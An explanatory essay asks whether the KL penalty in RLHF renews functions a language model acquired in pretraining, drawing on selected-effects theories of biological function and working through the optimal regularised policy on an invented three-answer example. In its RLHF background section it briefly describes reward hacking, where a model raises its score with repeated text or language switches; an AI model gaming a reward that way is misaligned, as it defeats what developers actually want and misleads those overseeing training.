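# Does the KL penalty in RLHF renew the functions a language model acquired in pretraining?

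## What is the question, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stage in the making of chatbots in which people's preferences between answers shape what a language model writes. It comes late. By then the model has already learned to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing, a stage that goes by the name of pretraining. Most versions of RLHF include a KL penalty, which is a cost for giving answers very different probabilities from the ones an earlier copy of the model gives them. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians behind the measure of difference.)

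Engineers use the KL penalty to keep training stable. It also raises a question from the philosophy of biology about what it takes for a trait to keep a function it acquired earlier. "Function" here means what a trait is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. If pretraining gives a language model functions in this sense, later training might end them, and the penalty might maintain them.

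### Functions and accidents

The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a noise, which is not its function even though doctors find it useful. Every healthy heart does both, so regularity can't distinguish a function from other effects.

The selected-effects theory explains a trait's function by its history. The philosopher Justin Garson states the traditional version roughly as follows: a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or some comparable selection process, recently selected it for. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped it badly, and the offspring inherited the better hearts. Beating hearts also make noise, but the noise didn't help animals reproduce. So pumping helps explain why there are hearts today, but, as *Function and Teleology* puts it, there is no sense in which the heart "is there" because of its sounds.

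Put this way, the theory also resolves an apparent paradox. On the leading hypothesis, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. But deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and an effect can't bring about its own cause. Garson's answer is that the effect and the cause belong to different generations. Zebras have stripes now partly because stripes deterred flies from earlier zebras.

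On this account, a function requires selection, and feedback alone is not enough. An early proposal by the philosopher Larry Wright required only that a thing have some effect and be there because it has that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample that Wright himself conceded. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, so Wright's proposal absurdly implies that conducting electricity is its function. Later versions of the theory rule the case out by requiring a history of selection, in which one variant does better than others because of what it does. The case is relevant here because a KL penalty also keeps something in place.

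Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, sets two conditions for any serious theory of function. It must separate functions from accidents. For example, noses are for breathing and not for holding up glasses, although they do both. It must also allow for malfunction, since a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping even though it fails to pump. A historical theory meets both conditions because it makes a heart's function depend on what happened to earlier hearts, which can differ from what the heart can do in its present state.

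The main alternatives define a part's function by what it contributes to the larger system around it. These theories have trouble explaining malfunction. If every heart in the world stopped pumping tomorrow, pumping would no longer be a typical contribution of hearts, so on this view hearts would have lost their function and none would be malfunctioning. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, who defends a view of this kind, avoids this result by measuring what is typical over a long period, possibly millennia. Garson replies that this makes function depend on history again.

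The historical view implies that a lion which popped into existence by chance, identical to any other lion, would have a heart with no function. Many philosophers find that hard to believe, and some reject the view. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) argues against the selected-effects theory, but describes it as the most widely accepted etiological account (an account that ties functions to the causal history of a trait). The question about the KL penalty mostly doesn't arise for someone who rejects the theory altogether and cares only about what a piece of behaviour contributes now. It matters to those who think that functions come from selection, especially if they also think that the selection must be recent.

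That last addition covers leftover traits such as the emu's wings. Selection favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, but nobody would say that an emu's wings are for flying. Versions of the theory that require recent selection are called "modern-history" theories.

### How a language model comes to answer questions

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. Repeating this over a vast collection of text, mostly from the web, produces the base model.

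A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

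Supervised fine-tuning is the first step from one to the other. Developers still train the model to predict the next token, but now only on questions or instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed about 10,000 examples for this step, according to Lambert. Afterwards, the model responds to a question in the form of an answer.

RLHF then changes the objective. People compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices so that it can score any answer. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's training used about 33,000 prompts for the reward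 model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt.

Pretraining corrects the model token by token against text that somebody else wrote. In RLHF, the model writes the candidate answers itself, and the score usually applies to the whole answer. Lambert adds that RLHF pushes the model away from bad answers, whereas fine-tuning on examples only shows it good ones.

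The reward is a stand-in for what people want, and a model can raise its score in ways that nobody wanted. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters as signs that training has gone wrong. To guard against such failures, developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the two usual reasons for the penalty: to prevent reward hacking (high scores without the quality that the scores should track) and to maintain linguistic competence. The second reason is close to the philosophical question, because linguistic competence comes largely from pretraining.

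Developers usually take the reference model from a later stage of training than the base model. Lambert reports that they most often use the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to a model that fine-tuning has already changed, and it can protect what the model acquired in pretraining only to the extent that fine-tuning preserved it.

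The recipe also varies. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include a KL penalty, but the developers of many reasoning models, which train for much longer on problems with checkable answers, have dropped it to let the model explore. The order of the stages can change too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models at various points in pretraining and found that it improved their results after as few as 4 billion tokens of text. It also notes growing interest in using reinforcement learning for pretraining itself. The puzzle about functions assumes the conventional order, in which next-token training comes first and reinforcement learning last, because "recent" has a clear meaning only if one kind of training has stopped when the other begins.

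### The puzzle

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) seems to come closest to addressing this question in print. On its account, pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. It does not select against falsehood as such, because the training procedure would not register that an output was false or incoherent. RLHF does select against falsehood, since it tends to weed out inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. The paper therefore argues that a model that has only gone through pretraining has the function of predicting the next token, while one that has gone through RLHF can acquire functions that include tracking the truth.

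Suppose that this is right, and that a function also depends on recent selection. Next-token training ended before RLHF began, and since then the reward model's score has determined which dispositions the model keeps. A function that depended on next-token training would then have been lost. The model might still produce the continuations that pretraining favoured, just as the emu still has wings though it no longer flies, but producing them would no longer be the function of any part of the model.

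The KL penalty casts doubt on this conclusion. Throughout RLHF it penalizes departures from the reference model, whose probabilities come mostly from pretraining. This resembles a process in biology: selection often keeps a trait as it is by removing worse variants when they arise. On modern-history theories, this is the kind of recent selection that sustains a function. If the penalty works the same way, it renews the functions from pretraining at every step. But the penalty may only slow change. In that case old behaviour survives RLHF, but not because it does anything useful, and on these theories it has no function, however long it lasts. No published work appears to treat the penalty in these terms, so an answer has to apply theories developed for hearts and wings to a case they were not meant to cover.

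One might object that RLHF is too small a part of training to take a function away. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that fine-tuning of any kind does not explain why today's language models are so impressive. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, improved on earlier models across a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning, even where those earlier models had been fine-tuned. For at least some models, reinforcement learning also uses much less computing power than pretraining. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, at 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model it was built on. He also warns that reinforcement learning's share is growing.

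All this shows where a model's abilities come from. But on a modern-history theory, a trait's function depends on why the trait has persisted recently, not on where it came from. The emu's wing isn't for flying, even though selection for flight built nearly everything that makes it a wing, over a far longer period than the emu has spent on the ground. Similarly, a short stage of training could end a function that a long one created, provided that the short stage is the right kind of process and nothing in it renews the old function.

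### An invented example

A small case helps to keep the alternatives apart. The numbers in it are made up, and no real model stands behind them. Someone asks a chatbot whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Many people believe that it does, and they are wrong. Suppose that only three answers are possible and that the reference model gives them these probabilities:

| Label | Answer | Probability under the reference model |
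|---|---|---|
| M | Yes, it causes arthritis (the popular misconception) | 0.6 |
| C | No, it does not (the correct answer) | 0.3 |
| D | "I don't know" | 0.1 |

The reference model would therefore repeat the misconception about six hundred times if asked a thousand times. Suppose also that these probabilities come from pretraining, because the misconception appeared more often than the correction in the pretraining text, and that supervised fine-tuning changed them little. RLHF starts from this model. The reward model may well give C the highest score, but the KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving far from the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy still gives M some of the time when training ends.

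That remaining M may be a leftover, a habit from pretraining that RLHF reduced but did not eliminate. Or the penalty may have actively kept it, in which case M might still have whatever function pretraining gave it, such as continuing a text the way people tend to continue it. We can't tell which description is right from the final probabilities alone, because both fit them.

Some philosophers hold that a signal is deceptive only if misleading its audience is part of its function. On this view, one has to know what function M has, if any, before calling it a deception. M would be a plain error if it were a leftover with no function, or if its only function were to match what people write, but it could be deceptive if training kept it because it misleads.

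## When does keeping a trait in place give it a function?

Answer M survives training under both descriptions, but for different reasons. Theories of function differ on which reasons for survival give a trait a function. Some require that selection recently removed worse alternatives, while others require only that the trait remained useful.

### Two definitions that require recent selection

Peter Godfrey-Smith's definition of 1994 has five clauses, which Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes in full. Take someone's heart, and the claim that its function is to pump blood. On Godfrey-Smith's definition the claim is true if and only if:

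1. the heart belongs to a family whose members get their properties by copying from earlier members;
2. members of that family are parts of a larger system that is biologically real, in this case an animal;
3. one of the properties that passes from copy to copy is a certain build, say chambers with muscular walls;
4. hearts like this one exist now partly because earlier hearts succeeded under selection in the recent past, by adding to the fitness of the animals that had them;
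5. selection favoured those earlier hearts because they pumped blood, and they pumped blood because of their build.

(Fitness is an animal's capacity to survive and reproduce, compared with its competitors.)

Clauses 4 and 5 matter most. Clause 4 requires recent selection to be part of the reason hearts still exist, so selection in the distant past is not enough. Clause 5 requires that hearts were selected because of one particular effect. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller, 1998) gives the example of a polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Bears with warm coats can't be fitter than bears with heavy coats, since they are the same bears. But only the warmth helped them survive, so only keeping the bear warm can be the coat's function.

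Godfrey-Smith included clause 2 to exclude genes that spread while harming the organism that carries them. One example is the segregation distorter, a fruit fly gene that disrupts sperm carrying the other version of the gene. In a male with one copy, 95–99% of the working sperm therefore carry it, while a male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. Disrupting sperm explains why the gene has persisted, but biologists don't call this its function because it does nothing for the fly.

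Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, is more permissive about such genes and allows them to have functions relative to themselves. On his definition, a trait has the function F if a "proximal selective explanation" of why some non-zero proportion of the population has the trait must cite F as having contributed to fitness.

The words "non-zero proportion" are there because an earlier definition, by Karen Neander, required the trait to become more common. Griffiths imagines a population of Doves, animals that settle disputes by posturing and back down from any serious attack. Then Hawks arrive, which fight. Hawks do well while they are rare, but as they spread they meet and injure one another more often, and under certain assumptions the population settles at a mixture of the two. Doves are now rarer, but some remain because they avoid injury. Avoiding injury is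 therefore a function of Dove behaviour, and the behaviour acquired that function while it was becoming less common.

In the arthritis example, if training lowered M's probability from 0.6 to 0.4, that would not by itself show that M had lost a function. Under Griffiths's definition, we would have to ask why M's probability was 0.4 and not zero.

The word "proximal" means that the selection must be recent. Griffiths specifies how recent, whereas Godfrey-Smith leaves "recent" undefined. Useless traits tend to degenerate, as the eyes of cave animals do, at a rate that depends on population size and how often mutations affect the trait. Griffiths calls a period "evolutionarily significant" for a trait if it is long enough that we would expect enough variants to arise for the trait to degenerate noticeably if it contributed nothing to fitness. Suppose, as an invented example, that this takes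 5,000 generations for the eyes of some fish. Selection for sight 2,000 generations ago would then count as recent, but selection 50,000 generations ago would not. In another species with much rarer mutations, selection 50,000 generations ago might still be recent.

A proximal selective explanation, then, is one in which selection acted during the last such period. Griffiths also allows cases in which selection would have acted during that period if the mutation rate had not fallen below expectation. He credits Neander with seeing the need for this clause. Without it, good eyes would lose their function if, by chance, no defective eyes appeared during that period, because selection would have had nothing to remove. Godfrey-Smith's definition requires that selection actually took place.

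### Why the selection should be recent

Schwartz, who rejects both definitions, sets out three reasons for wanting something like them.

A trait's use can change over time. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm and been used for flight only later, although some biologists think they were for flight from the start. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. Some eels stun their prey with electric organs that may once have only sensed it. If a trait's function were whatever effect selection first favoured, biologists would seldom know what any trait was for, and their beliefs about functions would often be wrong. Recent selection is easier to infer, and is more likely to have favoured the effect that biologists have in mind.

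Another reason for the modern-history view is that it keeps function and evolution partly separate. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a piece of behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops, what its current function is and how it evolved. If all of a trait's evolutionary history bears on its function, the last two questions are no longer separate. On the modern-history view, an evolutionary explanation may cite selection at any date, or no selection at all, whereas a functional explanation may cite only recent selection. Schwartz admits that this is not a very impressive distinction, but doubts that biology needs a stronger one.

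Griffiths includes a time limit mainly because of vestigial traits. If a theory didn't limit how long ago selection could have occurred, the emu's wing would still have the function of flight, and the human appendix would still have whatever function it had in distant ancestors.

### Traits that last without selection for what they do

Schwartz accepts these reasons but thinks requiring recent selection is the wrong response to them. A trait can be plainly useful for something even if there has been no recent selection for it.

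Natural selection acts on a trait only if the trait varies, offspring inherit the variation, and the variation affects fitness. Few studies have shown directly that all three conditions hold, and for most traits in most populations biologists don't have the data.

Selection can also reduce the variation it acts on. When a trait matters a lot to fitness, selection favours animals whose development produces it reliably despite mutations, a process called canalisation. Schwartz cites computer models in which genomes evolved to suppress the effects of mutations. Schwartz also cites an experiment in which Stephen Stearns and Tadeusz Kawecki inserted a piece of DNA at random places in the genomes of fruit flies and found that the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least.

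This evidence is suggestive at best. It shows only reduced variation, and Schwartz concedes that nobody knows how often canalisation removes heritable variation entirely. Canalisation also works by eliminating lineages that produce too many defective offspring, so the trait's usefulness still affects which lineages survive during that process. The trait can be useful without selection maintaining it only after the process ends, and only if variants really do stop appearing.

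His other argument is that even when variants do appear, they may disappear for reasons unrelated to the trait's supposed function. Suppose that all the birds of a species have one type of feather and that a mutation produces another type, less efficient in flight. If the new feathers also let in the cold, the mutants may die of hypothermia before they try to fly. Or the mutant chicks may look wrong to their parents and go unfed. Or the new feathers may be harmless, but the mutation that produces them may also damage some other tissue. In each case selection keeps the original feathers, but not because they are better for flying.

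Schwartz also gives a real case. Biologists studying a mouse gene called *Syk* believed it was crucial to the development of B cells, which are part of the immune system. To confirm this, they bred mice without the gene. Most of the mice died just before or after birth, apparently because *Syk* also helps blood vessels develop. So selection may maintain the gene for its role in the embryo rather than its role in the immune system.

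But these mice lacked the gene altogether, which weakens the case. A milder mutation might impair only the B cells and spare the blood vessels, and selection could then act on the gene's effect on the immune system. The experiment therefore shows that the gene's effect on blood vessels could account for its persistence, but not that it accounts for all of it.

Schwartz uses the term "non-selective maintenance" both for traits that persist for lack of variation and for traits that selection preserves for some other effect. The name is slightly misleading, since the second kind does involve selection. Under the KL penalty, old behaviour could survive RLHF either because training never tried an alternative or because the penalty suppressed the alternatives for reasons unrelated to what the behaviour does.

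Godfrey-Smith acknowledged that many traits may persist through various kinds of inertia, in which case many claims about functions are false. But he argued that if a function is supposed to explain why a trait exists, "there is no avoiding risks of this sort". Griffiths likewise noted that a trait might persist for lack of genetic variation, and left it to biologists to find out how common this is.

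Schwartz replies that the demand for recency makes the risk much worse, because it would be rare for a useful trait never to have been selected for its use, but it may be quite common for one not to have been selected for it recently. Godfrey-Smith also wanted a definition that fits how scientists use the concept, which includes sorting organs into kinds such as hearts. If an organ is a heart only when selection has recently favoured it for pumping, biologists could almost never be confident that anything was a heart. A defender might answer that biologists ignore non-selective maintenance when they assign functions, so the definition captures what they mean even if they are sometimes wrong. Schwartz finds no evidence that they ignore it, and they discuss it openly in some debates, such as the one over why certain birds help to raise other birds' young.

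Much of this objection concerns what biologists can know, so it is somewhat weaker for language models. The people who train a model can in principle record every answer it produced, along with the reward and penalty for each. The rest of the objection is about principle. Godfrey-Smith's position is consistent, but it implies that a feather that carries a bird through the air every day may not be for flying if no worse feathers have appeared recently.

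### Usefulness in place of selection

Schwartz's alternative is what he calls the "continuing usefulness" account, which he presented again in *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002). A type of trait has the function F at a given time if and only if two conditions hold:

- at some point before then, natural selection produced, modified or maintained the trait because doing F contributed to fitness; and
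- the trait has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction by doing F.

So selection is still necessary, but it may have happened long ago. Only the usefulness has to be recent. Flight feathers meet both conditions. They help birds fly today, and selection must have favoured them for flight at some point, because the microscopic hooks that lock their parts into a smooth surface would otherwise be inexplicable. The eyes of naked mole rats don't qualify, because they have not let the animals see for a long time. The account can therefore deny functions to vestiges without requiring anyone to show that selection has acted recently. Like Godfrey-Smith, Schwartz doesn't define "recently", but he expects most cases to be clear.

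Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Ruth Millikan had both wondered how anyone could tell that a trait contributes to fitness if selection is not currently maintaining it for that contribution. Schwartz answers that one can examine how the animal works. Feathers contribute to survival by enabling flight if flying helps the animal stay alive and the feathers help it fly. Biologists can establish this without knowing anything about competing variants, as both of his critics accept.

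Buller goes further and drops selection from the definition of function. On what he calls the weak theory, an effect is a function of a trait if the trait is hereditary and contributed to the fitness of its present owner's ancestors by having that effect. The strong theory also requires that the trait was at some point selected for because of that effect. Such selection requires that there were variants of the trait and that the trait's owners were fitter than the variants' owners because of the effect.

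The variants must also have faced the same conditions. Buller compares two people lifting identical chairs, one of which is bolted to the floor. If only one person succeeds, we can't tell from that who is stronger. Likewise, if one variant lives in a mild valley and another in a harsh one, the first variant's survival doesn't show that selection favoured it.

Buller's main example for the weak theory is an imaginary trait that helps make eggs or sperm and has never had an alternative, because no mutation produced one. It has never been selected for, so it has no function on the strong theory, although its owners could not reproduce without it. Buller thinks such cases exist. Field studies had found selection for many traits of bodily form, few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, most likely because biochemical traits vary less. Complex organs raise the same problem. Selection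 may favour one version of an organ over another when both share a component. That component never competed with an alternative, even though the organ can't work without it.

Under the weak theory, something can be useful without having a function. A flying fish has to return to the water to survive, and its weight brings it back, but that is not the function of its weight. Buller explains that no gene could make a fish weightless, so having weight at all is not a hereditary trait in the relevant sense. Weighing a particular amount is such a trait, and it could have a function. The theory therefore requires that alternatives to a trait be possible, but not that any ever existed.

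Whether dropping selection is legitimate depends partly on what functions are meant to explain. Buller argues that selection explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why any particular animal has it. On his view, that depends on what the animal inherited and how the trait helped its ancestors reproduce. Neander disagrees, arguing that complex traits need several mutations and that selection, by spreading the earlier ones through the population, makes it more likely that later ones will complete the set. Buller replies that this raises the chance that some animal will have the full set without favouring any particular one. He accepts that selection is needed to explain why a population has one trait rather than another. But he denies that functions are meant to explain this, because these theories define functions for particular hearts, not for hearts in general.

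### Building a trait and preserving it

Under the modern-history definitions, the selection that sustains a function can differ in kind from the selection that built the trait. In *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance of complex function*, Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021) think this difference matters. Positive selection spreads a new, better variant through a population, while purifying selection, the biologists' name for maintenance selection, removes worse variants as they arise.

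The two can be numerically indistinguishable. Suppose that 99% of the copies of a gene in a population are one version and 1% are another, less fit version. The common version may be a recent improvement that has almost taken over, or it may be the old standard, and the rare version a new mutation that selection is removing. Frequencies and fitness differences can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which version came first. The same is true of M.

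Brunet and colleagues use this distinction to define two concepts of function. On the strong concept, an effect is a trait's function if the trait originated by positive selection for that effect and positive or purifying selection for it continues. They use the term "relic" for a trait that was once under selection but no longer is. On the weak concept, an effect is a trait's function if there is purifying selection for that effect now and has been for some time, whatever the trait's origin.

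Brunet and colleagues defend the strong concept of function against Zdenka Brzović and Predrag Šuštar, who proposed a looser one to settle a dispute in genomics. In 2012 the ENCODE project had announced that 80.4% of the human genome consisted of "functional elements", and critics objected that a bit of DNA can take part in a chemical reaction without being for anything. Brunet and colleagues think contributing to fitness isn't enough for a function either, because an organism can come to depend on things that never benefited it.

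They describe two proteins that happen to stick together, which makes both more stable. Mutations that would have ruined either protein alone now do no harm, so they accumulate by chance. After a while neither protein is stable without the other, and purifying selection removes any mutant that loses one of them. Nothing has improved, and the organism may even be slightly worse off than if it had neither protein. They suspect that much of the spliceosome, the elaborate machinery that cuts unwanted stretches out of RNA, arose this way, since it seems no faster or more accurate than the simpler arrangement that preceded it.

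They add that a theory of function should help to explain how complex adaptations arose, which purifying selection cannot do. Someone who believed that God made eyes in a single day could agree that selection has removed blindness ever since. This is a good reason to distinguish the two processes, but less clearly a reason for modern-history theorists to change their definitions. They want functions to explain why a trait is still here, and purifying selection can explain that. Godfrey-Smith's five clauses don't mention how a trait originated, so in this respect his definition is closer to the weak concept than to the strong one.

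The word "weak" is now used for two different ideas. Brzović and Šuštar wrote that contributing to fitness is enough to give a trait a function, even without past selection for the trait, which is close to Buller's view. In the version that Brunet and colleagues discuss, purifying selection is necessary. The two versions differ when no worse variants arise, because the trait may still be just as useful even though there is nothing for selection to remove.

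Brunet and colleagues also point out that maintaining a trait includes repairing damage to it, as well as removing harmful mutations. In any finite population, slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance. Positive selection then repairs the damage, either by reversing the mutation or by favouring another that compensates for it. They cite a suggestion by Stefan Linquist and colleagues that biologists always specify whether they mean an "origin function" or a "maintenance function". In those terms, pretraining is the candidate source of a language model's origin functions, and the KL penalty is the candidate source of its maintenance functions.

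### How a function lapses

A trait can lose a function without deteriorating. Griffiths calls a trait a vestige relative to a function if, for an evolutionarily significant period, it has not contributed to fitness by performing that function. It is a vestige outright if this is true of all its past functions. His example of a relative vestige, taken from Darwin, is baring the teeth. Some primates did this in preparation for biting, and the gesture later came to express anger as well. In humans it only expresses anger, so it survives because it communicates and is a vestige relative to biting. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) contrast such traits, which persist by doing something new, with the wings of the weka, a flightless New Zealand bird whose ancestors had few predators to fly away from.

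An emu's wing has lost its function, so it isn't malfunctioning the way a heart in cardiac arrest is. Griffiths wants the period to be long partly so that traits don't lose and regain functions when the environment changes briefly. *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory of biological function* (Leahy and Huber 2017) develops a theory of function loss to defend the historical view against a rival that bases functions on what a trait would do in other possible circumstances.

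The theories disagree most sharply about traits that have not varied. Two traits, one useful and one useless, might both persist for a very long time because, by luck, no mutation affected them. For Godfrey-Smith, neither has a function, because neither was recently selected. Griffiths holds that the useful trait keeps its function, because selection would have protected it if the expected mutants had appeared. He counts the useless one as a vestige, even though it is intact, because selection would not have protected it.

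His solution makes the length of the period depend on the expected rate of mutation, so if mutations affecting a trait are extremely rare, the period becomes extremely long and very old selection still counts as recent. Taken literally, the solution has the awkward implication that a trait that could never vary would never become a vestige. Griffiths's clause about missing mutations also doesn't help with Schwartz's chilly feathers, because in that case the mutants did appear, and something other than their poor flying removed them.

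### What each theory requires of maintenance

The table applies the definitions to a persisting trait and one of its effects, F. The last two columns cover Schwartz's two kinds of non-selective maintenance, in cases where the trait is still useful for doing F.

| Theory | What must be true of the trait's origin? | What must have happened since? | Is F a function if no worse variants arose recently? | Is F a function if selection kept the trait only for another effect? |
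|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey-Smith | Nothing in particular | Recent selection for F | No | No |
| Griffiths | Nothing in particular | Selection for F within the evolutionarily significant period | Yes, if variants were due and failed to appear by chance | No |
| Schwartz | Selection for F at some time, which may be later than the origin | A recent, important contribution to survival and reproduction by doing F | Yes | Yes |
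| Buller, weak theory | The trait must be hereditary | A contribution to ancestors' fitness by doing F, with no date set | Yes | Yes |
| Brunet and colleagues, strong concept | Positive selection for F | Continued positive or purifying selection for F | No, on a strict reading | No |
| Brunet and colleagues, weak concept | Nothing in particular | Purifying selection for F, now and for some time before | No, on a strict reading | No |

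## What does the KL penalty do during training?

To apply any of these theories to M, we need to know how the penalty affects M's probability. For a question with only three possible answers, a short formula gives the probabilities that perfect training with both the reward and the penalty would produce. Real training only approximates these probabilities.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

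KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to some prompt, and ρ(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it. Then

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. In words: for each answer, divide the policy's probability by the reference model's and take the logarithm, then average the results, weighting each answer by how often the policy gives it. The average is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive if they don't.

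Suppose that training moves the probabilities of M, C and D from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.396, 0.538 and 0.066. M and D shrink by the same factor, so the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is −0.416 for both. For C it is +0.584. The average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.122.

The divergence is asymmetric because the weights come from the policy. It becomes infinite if the policy starts giving an answer that the reference model never gives, so an answer with zero probability under the reference must stay at zero, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes. It stays finite if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives. For example, a policy that never repeated the misconception, and split its answers between C and D in the old ratio of three to one, would have a divergence of only 0.92. The penalty is therefore much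 larger for adding new answers than for losing old ones. If the two models were swapped, as in KL(ρ ‖ π), dropping the misconception altogether would make the divergence infinite.

### The trade-off and its best solution

During RLHF, the training algorithm tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Give C a reward of 1 and the other two answers 0, and set β to 1. A policy that stays at the reference probabilities earns an average reward of 0.3 and pays no penalty. A policy that always gives C earns 1 but has a divergence of 1.204, for a total of −0.204, which is worse than no training at all. The policy with probabilities of 0.396, 0.538 and 0.066 earns 0.538 and pays 0.122, for a total of 0.416. No other policy does better.

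The best policy for any reward and any β above zero is

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, prove a more general version. A little algebra shows why it holds: the quantity to maximize equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy has no effect on β log Z, and the divergence that follows it reaches its minimum of zero only when π is π\*.

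For the knuckle question, the formula gives:

| β | M (misconception) | C (correct) | D ("I don't know") | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 1.11 |

With β at 10, the misconception is still the most likely answer even though it gets no reward, but with β at 0.2 the model almost never gives it.

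M and D earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies both by the same number. M therefore stays exactly six times as likely as D at every β (rounding hides this in the table), even though admitting ignorance, as D does, is arguably much better than repeating a myth. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* derives the general rule that, among answers with equal rewards, the optimum preserves the reference model's proportions. This also applies to good answers. If the reference model gives some other correct wording once in a million times, and that wording earns the same reward as C, it will stay 300,000 times rarer than C however weak the penalty is.

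If all three answers earned the same reward, the exponential factors would cancel and the optimum would be the reference model. So where the reward doesn't distinguish between answers, the optimum keeps the reference model's relative odds, which could preserve much of its phrasing and tone. But exact ties are probably rare, because a reward model gives most pairs of answers at least slightly different scores. A small β magnifies these differences, so that at β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by more than seven.

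None of this applies if β is exactly zero, because *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the objective in that case as making no reference to the base model. In the knuckle example, C would win. If several correct answers had equal rewards, any mixture of them would be equally good, whereas even a tiny penalty would favour the mixture the reference model already had.

### From the formula to a training run

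A language model has too many possible answers to list, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. The policy generates an answer, and the training program calculates the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer.

An early version of the method comes from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward with an adjusted one:

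R(y) = r(y) − β · log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

This adjustment can raise an answer's score as well as lower it. If the policy gives an answer less often than the reference model does, the logarithm is negative and the answer's score rises. At the optimum for β = 1, M's score rises by 0.416 and C's falls by 0.584, which leaves M, C and D all with an adjusted reward of 0.416. Because these rewards are equal, changing the policy's probabilities would not increase the average adjusted reward.

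Developers have since tried other estimates, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares several. InstructGPT used the plain logarithm, which gives the right value on average but is negative for some tokens. DeepSeekMath, a 2024 model, used a variant that has the same average and is never negative. It also introduced GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Lambert explains that in GRPO the penalty usually goes directly into the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) rather than the reward.

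These choices can affect training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that, with the DeepSeekMath variant, when the policy is far less likely to produce a token than the reference model is, the updates push disproportionately hard to make that token likely again. The resulting noise accumulated and made training unstable, so DeepSeek corrected the estimate.

Training also does not always reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes diverged from the reference by quite different amounts. Differences between the reward models may explain some of this, but runs that all reached the same optimum would have had the same divergence. In some experiments they adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a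 language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that corrects the answer about knuckles may disturb the answers to other questions.

### Which model serves as the reference?

The penalty preserves the behavior of whichever model supplies ρ. In their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For summarizing text, they used the pretrained model as the reference. For continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, they used a version fine-tuned on books. In every experiment they also sharpened the reference model's probabilities, which made likely tokens likelier, so the summarization reference was close to the base model but not identical to it. At the setting for the style tasks, a token that had been six times as likely as another became about thirteen times as likely.

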